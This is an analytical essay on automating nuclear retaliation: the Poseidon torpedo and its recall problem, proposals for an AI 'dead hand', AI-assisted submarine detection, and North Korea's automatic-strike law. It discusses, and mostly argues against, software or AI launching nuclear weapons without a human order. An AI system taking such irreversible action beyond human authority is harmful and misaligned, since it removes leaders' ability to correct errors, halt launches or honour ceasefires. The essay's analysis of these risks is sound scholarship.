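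### Forty hours with no way to stop it

A missile from Russia takes about 40 minutes to reach New York. At 70 knots, Poseidon would take about 41 hours from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, about 57 hours from near Bear Island, between Norway and Svalbard, and about 10.5 hours from near Bermuda. A more direct route could save several hours on the longer runs, but travelling more slowly to stay quiet would add far more. Army Recognition calculates that a run of 3,300 nautical miles from the Norwegian Sea to the American east coast would take 66 hours at 50 knots and 110 hours at 30.

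Horowitz and colleagues warn that such a long journey could make a war harder to end. If a submarine in the Denmark Strait fired Poseidon at New York at noon on Monday, the torpedo would arrive at 5 a.m. on Wednesday. If the two governments agreed to stop fighting at noon on Tuesday, it would arrive 17 hours into the ceasefire. If Russia could not recall it, Russian leaders would have to choose between keeping quiet and warning the Americans. A warning would give people time to leave the city and the US Navy a chance to sink the torpedo. But the American government, which might still have hundreds of missiles ready, would also learn that its enemy was about to destroy New York after agreeing to stop fighting.

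If Poseidon could be reliably recalled, its slow journey would be an advantage. Leaders who had launched it on a false warning would have more than a day to discover their mistake, much longer than the old airborne alert bombers allowed. If it could not be recalled, launching it would be as irrevocable as launching a missile, even though it would take longer than a bomber to reach its target.

Recall by radio is difficult because seawater absorbs radio waves, high frequencies fastest. Navies have therefore built huge transmitters that work at about 80 hertz, far below the frequencies of ordinary radio. Even at 80 hertz, a signal loses about 63% of its strength in every 30 metres of seawater. About 4% is left at a depth of 100 metres, and less than a trillionth at 1,000 metres, where Poseidon can reportedly travel. To receive a recall by radio, the torpedo would have to come up at set times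 or trail a long aerial, which would be hard at 70 knots. Sound travels much further under water, but Poseidon would have to detect the message over its own noise and verify that it did not come from an enemy. As with uncrewed bombers, an intruder could also exploit any channel that accepts a recall.

Russia could instead program Poseidon to follow the B-52s' rule and turn back unless it received a fresh order, but an enemy could then save New York by destroying the transmitters. Lemmer describes a war in which the United States has already killed Russia's leaders and disabled its satellites while Poseidon is still on its way. Designers of a weapon meant for that situation would have good reason to leave out any rule that made it stop when it received no signal. It is not publicly known whether Poseidon can receive a recall order.

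These limits would be more dangerous if software had decided to fire. If a submarine's software wrongly classified the situation as war, it might correct the error a few hours later, when the submarine picked up ordinary radio broadcasts, but by then it would be too late to recall the torpedoes.

### Missile defence and the case against Poseidon

Putin presented Poseidon in March 2018 as an answer to American missile defence. Liang and Karamitsu (2025), in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, note that he also blamed the American withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. He feared that interceptors would eventually make Russia's missiles worthless. A torpedo avoids interceptors by travelling underwater. The argument has gained some force since the United States began planning Golden Dome, a much larger missile defence system.

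James Mattis, then the American defence secretary, replied in 2018 that Poseidon changed nothing, because Russian missiles could already destroy American cities. Lemmer quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who wrote that improving existing weapons would have been "infinitely cheaper". Horowitz and colleagues expect Poseidon to improve Russia's position only marginally, because a torpedo can reach ships and coasts but not the missile silos, command bunkers and cities of the American interior.

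Mattis's reply holds as long as Russian missiles can get through. If a future defence could stop most of them, a few torpedoes aimed at New York and Los Angeles might be enough to deter an attack, even though they could not reach any silos. Poseidon therefore makes some sense as insurance, though it is expensive insurance against a defence that does not yet exist. The Insider reports accusations that the programme was also partly intended to divert state money.

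Poseidon partly fits Horowitz and colleagues' claim about insecure states. Russia feared that defences would stop its warheads in flight, threatening its ability to retaliate, and it responded with an uncrewed nuclear weapon. But letting a submarine launch without an order would not help warheads get past defences, and Russia kept a crew aboard the submarine that carries Poseidon.

The submarines that carry Poseidon are also its weak point. If the Belgorod and the Khabarovsk hold six torpedoes each, an enemy that followed and sank both could destroy 12 Poseidons before any were launched. Russia could reduce that danger by building more carriers or by keeping them in waters its navy can defend, since the torpedo's range makes long voyages unnecessary. A state that could do neither might prefer to leave the torpedoes at sea without a submarine, but it could then no longer count on reaching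 them with an order.

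## The proposal for an automated American response, and whether submarines are getting easier to find

Russia appears to have left the final step to people in both Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating without the leadership, and Poseidon. In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence suggested that the United States might have to go further. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The system would be at headquarters rather than aboard a submarine, but they proposed it because they feared that a first strike would leave nobody able to order retaliation. That fear is also the most likely reason to build a submarine that launches by itself.

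### Six minutes to decide

Lowther and McGiffin begin by claiming that leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A RAND engineer they quote thought that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but they fly low and by roundabout routes, so radar may miss them. One Russian company sells a cruise missile launcher that looks like an ordinary shipping container.

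They add that an enemy could aim the first of these weapons at the president and the command links in the hope of escaping retaliation. They conclude that the president may have to choose the responses in advance and leave AI to detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. They acknowledge that this goes beyond Perimeter, because the AI would assess the attack and select the response.

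The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI's failures "are numerous", and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can the board game Go. They also wrote that the United States could instead build forces able to absorb a first strike, attack first when it had good intelligence that a strike was coming, or place missiles so close to its enemies that they had as little warning as it did. They worried that the first option meant accepting many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders, before any reply. It would also mean redesigning a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

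*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the proposal in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would work through a set of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president the response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy about the switch, much as Belyakov had suggested in Moscow in 1985. The idea of fixing decisions in advance and using AI only to interpret sensor data comes from a design that the US Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous naval vessels.

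Lowther and McGiffin also cite an American precedent. They say early B-52s carried a device that would set off the nuclear bombs if enemy defences had disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. The device was a fail-deadly system for a single bomber, though much simpler than software that determines whether a war has begun.

The proposal's main safeguard against error is that several algorithms of different design must agree, and a person has to step in if they don't. But if the algorithms all use data from the same satellites, one fault can make them all wrong, as one overheated motor disabled several telephone lines in 1961. Requiring agreement also makes the system slower to recognise a real attack. If each of three algorithms independently detects 95% of attacks, all three detect about 86%. The other 14% need a person, and the system is meant for a war in which there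 may be no time to consult one.

### Short warning and the submarines at sea

O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, published the most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet*, a month after the first article. It disputed the claim about how much time leaders would have to respond. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time between launch and impact. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast could surprise Washington, but they could do so during the Cold War too.

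O'Brien is right about the time from launch to impact, but there may be less time to confirm that an attack is real. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines weapons that would carry a warhead part of the way round the Earth in a low orbit. Ground radars can detect a warhead on a normal path from 4,000 to 5,000 km away. They might not detect one flying at an altitude of 120 km until it was about 1,000 km away. At roughly 8 km a second, that would leave two minutes. Satellites could still detect the launch, but the United States relies on radar to confirm satellite warnings. The drawback for the attacker is that, over 10,000 km, the same missile could carry only a third to a half of its normal load this way.

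Other new weapons change less. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) finds that the nuclear-powered missile does not obviously transform Russia's ability to strike, since the country already has a large and varied arsenal.

Even if leaders have less time, retaliation would not necessarily fail, because short warning endangers bombers on runways and missiles in silos but not submarines hidden at sea. O'Brien points out that the United States always has missile submarines at sea, and it keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does. Lowther and McGiffin never ask whether these submarines would survive. Their argument holds only if an enemy can either find the submarines or stop an order from reaching them, and these two problems have different remedies.

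| Problem | AI at headquarters | A submarine that can launch by itself | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president has too little time | Could respond at once | Little help, since a hidden submarine can wait | Rely on the submarines and decide later |
| The leaders are dead but the links work | Could send the order | Could retaliate | A successor, or a commander with predelegated authority |
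| The links are cut | No help | Could retaliate | More relays, mobile command posts, letters of last resort |
| The enemy can sink the submarines | Helps only if it orders a launch first | Helps only if it fires first | Quieter submarines, more of them, or better protection |

If the communication links were cut, neither a president nor a computer at headquarters could reach a submarine. The computer would need extra relays, which could also carry a human order. The Lowther and McGiffin system would be most useful for missiles in silos.

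### Cheaper ways to keep retaliation possible

O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure and a new presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, which would give a president more hours to decide. Feaver and Geers thought building networks for every worst case would be ruinously expensive. For submarines, though, the network does not have to work at every moment. A relay that reaches a hidden crew three days after the attack is still in time. A surviving leader could also decide not to order a launch, which would be impossible if software had already launched the weapons.

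O'Brien also suggests sending American submarines out with letters of last resort. The navy would then have to remove the coded locks on their missiles or put the codes aboard, and either step would make an unauthorised launch easier.

Human predelegation has more precedent. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Predelegation would work if the leaders died but some communication links survived, and it leaves the decision to an officer who can doubt a report. Its old weakness is that the officer might act too soon, as LeMay said he would. Of these remedies, better communications should come first, because they make retaliation more certain without giving any person or machine new authority to launch.

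American officials have shown little interest in automating the launch decision. In *Strangelove redux* (2019), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Matt Field noted the proposal's "eerie similarities" to earlier systems. The nuclear command came closest to answering the proposal in March 2025, when General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Shanahan quotes Cotton as saying that the command would use AI to speed up decisions, but that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Cotton was not replying to Lowther and McGiffin by name, and using AI to speed up decisions is close to their manual mode. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses at the Pentagon.

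Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, argued in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States had planned extensively for an attack on its leaders, so taking humans out of the decision would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit". He thought fully autonomous nuclear weapons might also add little to the missiles and crewed forces that states already have. He believed Russia was different because it did not trust its people to obey a launch order. However, the former Soviet officers who described Perimeter stressed the fear that an attack would kill the country's leaders.

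### What it takes to sink a hidden submarine

An enemy who can detect a submarine cannot necessarily destroy it. According to Horowitz and colleagues and to Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, hunters have to complete a chain of steps:

1. Detect: a sensor picks up a trace of a submarine, usually its sound.
2. Classify: the hunters establish that it is a missile submarine and not something else.
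3. Locate: they work out its position closely enough to aim a weapon.
4. Track: they keep contact as it moves.
5. Attack: a ship, aircraft or submarine comes within range and sinks it before it can fire.

The main tool for finding submarines is passive sonar, which listens without making a sound. Stefanick explains that software has to test the ocean's noise for signs of a submarine thousands or millions of times an hour. At a million tests an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but it will then miss the quietest submarines, the ones they most want to find.

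The submarine also moves. A ship that sweeps an area in parallel strips will eventually cross a stationary object, but a submarine may move into a strip the ship has already searched. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding the target by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed to sweep the area once. The chance is 63% after *T* and 95% after 3*T*, and it never reaches 100%. The formula assumes a sensor that never misses within its range and never gives a false alarm, so a real search would do worse.

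Identifying a submarine's type is difficult even at close range. Finabel (2026), a European army organisation, reports that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. Active sonar, which sends out pulses and detects their echoes, tends to be worse at this.

A hunter using passive sonar has to manoeuvre to locate a submarine, because the sonar at first gives only a direction. Active sonar can be heard from much further away than it can detect anything, so using it warns the submarine. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide, as the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant did in the Atlantic in 2009. Both carry nuclear missiles, and neither crew seems to have noticed the other boat in time.

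A disarming strike has to complete the chain for every submarine at nearly the same time, since the loss of one would alert the leaders and the other crews. If a state has eight missile submarines at sea and the enemy has a 90% chance of completing each of the five steps, the enemy has a 59% chance of sinking any one submarine but only a 1.5% chance of sinking all eight. With a 99% chance at each step, the chance of sinking all eight rises to 67%, which leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine survives with its missiles. This calculation treats the eight hunts as independent. A breakthrough that worked against one submarine might work against every submarine of the same class, so the real chance of sinking all eight could be higher.

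An enemy might instead sink the submarines one at a time in a long conventional war. Stefanick recalls that the US Navy, in its 1986 Maritime Strategy, openly planned to threaten Soviet missile submarines in every phase of a war. Attacks on ordinary submarines could also hit missile submarines by mistake. Either kind of attack would be especially dangerous if a submarine could launch by itself, because its sensors would register torpedoes and explosions even though the war had not become nuclear.

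### The case that the oceans are becoming transparent

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that new technology is undermining the concealment that mobile nuclear forces depend on. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their view that once an enemy can find hidden forces, everything that depends on moving and dispersing them becomes fragile. *Transparent Oceans*, an Australian National University report by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, goes further and warns that the task of escaping new detection methods "may be insuperable".

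Others expect this much sooner. In *AI, drone ships, new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide*, published by City St George's, a university in London, the engineer David Stupples suggests that sensors may make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. AI would combine faint signals from many sources and predict where a submarine was going. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* says that drones will eventually be able to track American missile submarines. These drones would be small and slow, so submarines would have trouble hearing them. But they still need better sonar, and enough power to operate for long periods without a mother ship.

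China has the best-known programme for detecting submarines. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told an American congressional commission about a planned network called Transparent Ocean, which would connect seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites to an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Chinese researchers have also tested a drone-carried quantum sensor designed to detect the slight magnetic disturbance a submarine causes. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that such a network could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%, but notes significant caveats to these claims.

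McGuire opposes automating the launch decision but is "profoundly worried" about submarines. He thinks AI's ability to pick out faint signals will make it impossible to rely on hiding such large vessels, perhaps within five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed with him, doubts this will happen soon, but says even a 10% rise in the risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

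### Why most recent studies expect submarines to stay hidden

The technical studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly support Vaddi. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and the gain was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. An MIT bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, reaches a similar conclusion about magnetic sensors, because software struggles to separate a submarine's faint magnetic field from natural noise.

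Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because AI cannot recover a signal that the sensor never received clearly, and the defender can add noise, jamming and decoys. The sensors and drones used to hunt submarines can also protect them, and are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant oceans. Satellite radar can sometimes see a submerged submarine's effects on the surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for a slow, deep submarine.

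Antineutrinos are a good test of whether submarines are getting easier to find, because a submarine cannot muffle them. Nuclear reactors give off these particles in huge numbers, and seawater does not stop them. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculated what it would take to detect a submarine this way. A single detector holding 20,000 tonnes of liquid in the Strait of Gibraltar would register about 1.6 antineutrinos from a submarine passing at 18 knots, against an expected background of 0.11. If the operators raised the alarm at two detections, they would detect about half of these submarines. With one test every six hours, they would have a false alarm about every six weeks. A submarine that halved its speed would produce roughly a quarter of the signal.

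Submarines are much harder to detect in the open ocean. Hallsjö estimates that a barrier across the 800 km of water between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would need about 80 such detectors, containing 1.6 million tonnes of liquid in total, and would still produce only a weak signal. An enemy could hardly build this barrier in secret or protect it in a war, and it would show only that a submarine had crossed it.

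Drones would also have trouble reporting the submarines they find, because seawater interferes with their signals just as it does with orders sent to submarines. Horowitz told the commission that AI is therefore unlikely to make the oceans transparent, and that the Chinese network was still at the stage of research and prototypes.

Cote (2019) writes in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans* that how exposed a submarine is depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean and are probably the quietest in the world. Russian and Chinese submarines have to set out from ports near American allies, so both navies keep them in "bastions", seas close to home that ships, aircraft and mines can defend. Even there, finding them is far from certain. A retired American naval intelligence officer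 testified in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them in a crisis.

The sceptics have the better case for the present and probably for the next decade, at least for American submarines. Their longer forecasts deserve less confidence. Better batteries, cheaper drones and faster AI could arrive together, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that the danger would grow if they advanced faster than most experts assume. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming changes the way sound travels under water, which could make submarines harder to find in some places and easier in others. A navy that achieved a breakthrough in detection would also have good reason to keep it secret.

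### Whether a submarine hides better without a crew

A submarine with no crew would not have to return to port for food or rest. Horowitz suggests that it might stay at sea for years, which could make retaliation more reliable for a state with few submarines. A submarine that spends two months on patrol for every four in port is at sea a third of the time, so a state needs three to keep one on patrol. If it could stay out for 12 months between four-month stays in port, it would be at sea three-quarters of the time. It would also make fewer trips in and out of harbour, when satellites can see it and an enemy submarine can start to follow it.

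Even without a crew, a submarine would need a large hull to carry Trident missiles, which are more than 13 metres tall. Today's American missile submarines are about 170 metres long and 13 metres across. A much smaller submarine would need smaller weapons, probably with a shorter range, and would have to patrol closer to its targets. Its hull would be harder to detect because it would make a weaker echo and disturb the water less. But it would have less room for the long arrays of microphones that detect faint sounds, so it would be worse at hearing anything hunting it.

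The largest uncrewed submarines today are far from able to fill this role. China is testing two designs about 40 metres long and two to three metres across, with a reported range of 18,500 km. The American Orca is 26 metres long and has a range of 12,000 km. At its listed speed of 15 km an hour, it would cover that distance in about 33 days, while a crewed nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months. Orca's diesel engines need air, so, like B-59, it must come up to recharge its batteries.

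A patrol lasting years would need a nuclear reactor, which a crew normally looks after. Pumps and valves wear out, and machinery that was silent in port may start to rattle. Stefanick stresses that keeping a submarine quiet takes skilled technicians, and that over the next 20 years survival will depend more on good maintenance than on new designs. A sailor can find and fix a loose part, but an uncrewed submarine might stay noisy for months or have to come home early. Engineers could add spare pumps and simpler machinery, but these would take up some of the space saved by removing the crew.

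For the next decade or so, an uncrewed missile submarine would therefore probably be easier to find than a well-maintained crewed one, unless it stayed in defended waters. There it could return to port often for repairs, but it would lose much of the benefit of long patrols.

### Fear of exposure, true or not

Horowitz still expects the states least sure of their ability to retaliate to take the most risks with AI, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. A government's belief that an enemy can track its submarines could push it towards autonomous launch, even if that belief is false.

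Such a belief is hard to disprove, because a navy that never notices anyone following its submarines can't tell whether nobody is there or the followers are very quiet. The enemy may also boast about sensors that don't work or hide working ones. The Chinese claim of 5% survivability may be such a boast. China seems to share this fear. Horowitz told the commission that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American surveillance, and uncrewed vessels as a way to regain the initiative. There is no public evidence that China plans to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vessels.

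Excitement about AI can also distort the decision. Horowitz describes how people expect too much of many technologies early on. A government that expects too much of AI may overestimate both the enemy's ability to find its submarines and its own software's ability to recognise a nuclear war. It would then adopt a dangerous system to counter a threat that did not exist. Its rivals might do the same. Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is reducing human control over nuclear decisions could be destabilising.

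A state that fears for its submarines can respond without automating them. It can build quieter ones, guard them better or keep them nearer home, where orders are also easier to deliver. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet navy had good reason to fear for its missile submarines, because the American attack submarines hunting them were far superior. It responded by moving them into defended bastions, with their crews still aboard.

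## North Korea's rule on automatic retaliation, and a test of whether such threats work

Horowitz thinks North Korea is one of the states that might be tempted to automate. A law its parliament passed in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces. In May 2026 several news outlets reported this rule as though it were new or part of the country's revised constitution. The constitution contains a different rule, and the difference affects who would decide to launch.

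### Two texts that the press ran together

Article 3 of the 2022 law has three parts, according to *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network. Under the first, Kim Jong Un alone commands the nuclear forces. Under the second, a state nuclear command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, helps him make and carry out decisions. The third provides for an automatic strike that follows an "operation plan decided in advance". This part was new in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

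North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026. DW reported that outsiders first saw the text in May, when South Korea's Unification Ministry shared a copy. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that North Korea posted it on an official website only in November. According to Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, a South Korean newspaper found that the two versions agree.

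The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the constitution's old and new wording. The old Article 103 made Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the commander of all the armed forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. The new Article 89 explicitly gives him command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. Neither article mentions an automatic strike.

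Fox News called the automatic strike rule an "updated provision". The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* attributed it to a "revised Article 3" of the nuclear law, although the quoted words match those that North Korea's state news agency published in 2022. The headline of Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* places the rule in the constitution, but the article correctly attributes it to the law.

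The 2022 rule is close to a standing order, while the 2026 rule lets Kim predelegate launch authority to a group that could decide not to fire. Neither text specifies which rule would apply if Kim had delegated his authority and an attack then endangered the command system.

Analysts disagree about how new the delegation is. *Quick Take*, from an American think tank's North Korea website, 38 North, considers it "highly probable" that Article 89 only makes existing plans public, and traces those plans to the 2022 law. The Institute for the Study of War says North Korea had never before mentioned delegating nuclear command. The Institute is right about the wording, because the 2022 law does not provide for passing launch authority to anyone. But the plans are secret, so 38 North may still be right that they existed before Article 89.

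Under Article 89, Kim "may" delegate the authority, according to both the Institute's translation and the Russian state agency Sputnik's account of the text posted in November, although the Institute's summary uses "should". Kim can therefore choose never to delegate it. 38 North describes the authority as covering a counterstrike, but the translated sentence doesn't limit it to that.

### Officers with orders, as far as anyone can tell

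In the summer of 2022, shortly before the law appeared, a group of American researchers finished a study of how Kim could ensure retaliation if he were killed. They described five models in 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022).

| Model | Who decides to launch if Kim is dead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nobody, since officers carry out an order he prepared | No flexibility, and enemies have a strong reason to target Kim |
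| Devolution | A successor named beforehand | The successor could become a rival, or might choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Nobody, unless Kim gave the order before he died | Kim might give the order too early or too late |
| Predelegation | Military officers | They may misread the situation, and Kim loses some of his absolute authority |
| Hybrid | Officers of a few elite units, for short-range weapons only | The same danger of misjudgement, in fewer units |

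The researchers judged the 2022 law closest to the automatic model, in which Kim prepares or records an order and commanders receive it if he fears an attack is about to remove him. The officers decide nothing, but they still have to pass the order on and fire the missiles, so "automatically" would describe how promptly they must obey. The researchers also took the command organisation, which assists Kim from the decision to its execution, as a sign that people remained part of the process.

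In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment similarly called a technical fail-deadly system unlikely for now. He expected a more bureaucratic arrangement, such as a senior party official confirming Kim's death and thereby releasing the weapons.

Lee instead thinks the clause describes something like Perimeter, warns against treating it as predelegation, and expects North Korea to try to build such a system in the long term. Lee describes Perimeter as launching its command rocket by itself, but in most of the detailed accounts, officers do this, so a North Korean copy might also rely on officers. Lee also points out that North Korea's early warning is weak, which would make an automatic trigger harder to build.

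None of these analysts has identified equipment, a test or an official statement showing that a machine can trigger a launch. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim told a party congress in 2026 to develop AI for national defence, but the institute does not connect this with nuclear launch. The law most likely binds human officers.

The condition for the strike is more worrying than the word "automatically". Perimeter required evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, whereas the North Korean clause requires only an attack that endangers the command system, which a few conventional missiles could do. South Korea openly plans such attacks. Its "Kill Chain" strategy calls for striking the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a nuclear attack seems imminent. A companion plan calls for punishing the leadership after a nuclear attack. Read literally, the clause might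 also cover a cyberattack that shut down Kim's communications. An officer holding the prepared order would have to judge whether an attack or a fault had cut the telephone line, much as General Power did in 1961.

Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, warned that automating command at lower levels could make a crisis less stable. The 38 North researchers also worried that if Kim Jong Un doubted his prepared order would get through, he would have a reason to use his weapons before an attack could stop him.

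Neither text gives launch authority to an individual submarine or missile launcher. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons, and the Institute for the Study of War expects North Korea to keep spreading them across mobile platforms. Launchers hiding in remote areas may lose contact with headquarters, and Article 89 does not authorize them to fire on their own, because it passes launch authority to another central body. For a launcher to fire after losing contact, Kim would have to authorize its commander or its software in advance.

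Kim has little reason to like the first option. He replaces his senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did, which the 38 North researchers took as a sign of distrust. Horowitz and colleagues argued that such distrust can make automation attractive. So far, however, North Korea's published rules rely on people Kim has chosen himself.

### The killing of Iran's leader

On 28 February 2026 Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military officials. Eight weeks earlier American forces had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bulin, drawing on a South Korean newspaper, calls the North Korean amendments a likely response to both events. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, told The News that "Iran was the wake-up call", because the attack had removed most of the leadership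 at once.

North Korea adopted the automatic strike rule more than three years before these events, so it cannot have been a response to them. Kim had other reasons to fear a decapitation strike in 2022. According to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, the Trump administration had updated its plans for such a strike during the crisis of 2017. In 2022 South Korea's new president was funding Kill Chain, which Kim mentioned by name in his speech on the law.

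The delegation clause is a better candidate. Parliament adopted it 23 days after Khamenei's death, and the events in Iran showed how quickly an attack could remove a country's leaders. But Lankov conceded that the policy may have existed before, and 38 North thinks it had been in the war plans for years. North Korea announced the 2022 law at once but waited more than seven months to post the amended constitution, which counts against the idea that it wrote the clause mainly as a warning.

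### Why a leader might want to give up the choice

North Korea's 2022 law is partly meant to make its threat of automatic retaliation believable. Panda thought the law's basic purpose was to warn the United States and South Korea that killing Kim would not spare them.

Strategists have discussed a weakness in threats of nuclear retaliation since the 1950s. Once an enemy has destroyed a country, retaliation cannot bring anyone back, would kill millions more people, and might provoke further attacks on the survivors. A leader could reasonably decide against it, and an enemy who expected this might risk the first strike. Threats made for gain are even harder to believe. If a state threatens nuclear war to keep a province it has seized, and its opponent can retaliate, carrying out the threat would mean the state's own destruction.

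The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way round this in the 1960s. His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, they know they must swerve to avoid a crash. Political scientists call this tying one's hands, which means making a threat believable by giving up the choice to back down.

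Schelling also showed that a threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. If two climbers share a rope, neither can credibly threaten to jump. But one of them can step closer to the edge, where both might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

States have tied their hands by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break, putting forces on high alert and giving officers launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that in each case a person still has to choose to fire. Software would not weigh the consequences unless somebody programmed it to. The scientist in the film *Dr. Strangelove* calls the Soviet doomsday machine "completely credible, and convincing" because its decision process "rules out human meddling". Real systems would tie a leader's hands less tightly than the film's machine, because people would have to build them, switch them on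 and decide whether to include an override.

Tying a leader's hands addresses doubts about their will to retaliate more than doubts about their ability to do so. An enemy planning to kill Kim probably hopes that no order to retaliate will get out, rather than that his successors will be merciful. A submarine that could fire by itself would address both doubts, provided that the enemy knew about it and believed it could do so.

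### A steering wheel nobody can see

Throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken works because the other driver sees it happen. An enemy cannot see that a submarine's software will launch without an order. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers this objection to its own theory. A state is very unlikely to show its enemy the source code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if it did, the enemy could not check that the submarine was running the same code, or that technicians would not change it the next day.

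If a state gains an advantage by announcing that its retaliation is automatic, it may as well bluff. A bluff brings some of the benefit without the risk that a faulty machine starts a war. The enemy can work this out too, so it has good reason to doubt any such announcement. It also knows that political leaders dislike handing important decisions to anyone, let alone a computer.

Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons why an enemy might still believe the claim. Recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible. A leader losing a war may seem desperate enough to automate retaliation, and an autocrat who distrusts the army may seem to prefer machines. Spies or intercepted messages might confirm the claim. States also have some reason to be honest, because others would be less likely to believe a state's next announcement if they had caught it bluffing.

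An enemy also doesn't have to be sure. Suppose it thinks that a human leader would carry out a threat one time in 20. Suppose it also thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader has switched on a machine that would certainly fire. The total chance of a nuclear attack is then 20% plus a twentieth of the remaining 80%, which is 24%. The announcement has made the threat almost five times as likely in the enemy's eyes, even though the enemy thinks it is probably a lie. (These numbers are invented. If the enemy already took the human threat seriously, the announcement would add much less.)

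A successful bluff has its own dangers. If an enemy believed the bluff, it might automate its own forces in response or try harder to destroy the submarines before a war.

North Korea's clause on automatic retaliation fits this pattern. It was easy to publish, outsiders cannot check whether North Korea has prepared to carry it out, and it may make an attacker hesitate either way.

### Russia invades Estonia, in a questionnaire

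No state has ever tried to coerce another by announcing an automated nuclear launch system, so there are no historical cases to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three experiments in Britain, registering their predictions in advance. The participants were members of the public in the first two and members of Parliament in the third.

All participants read a story set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there, but does not mention nuclear weapons. The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO defied this warning. They also said whether Britain should defy it.

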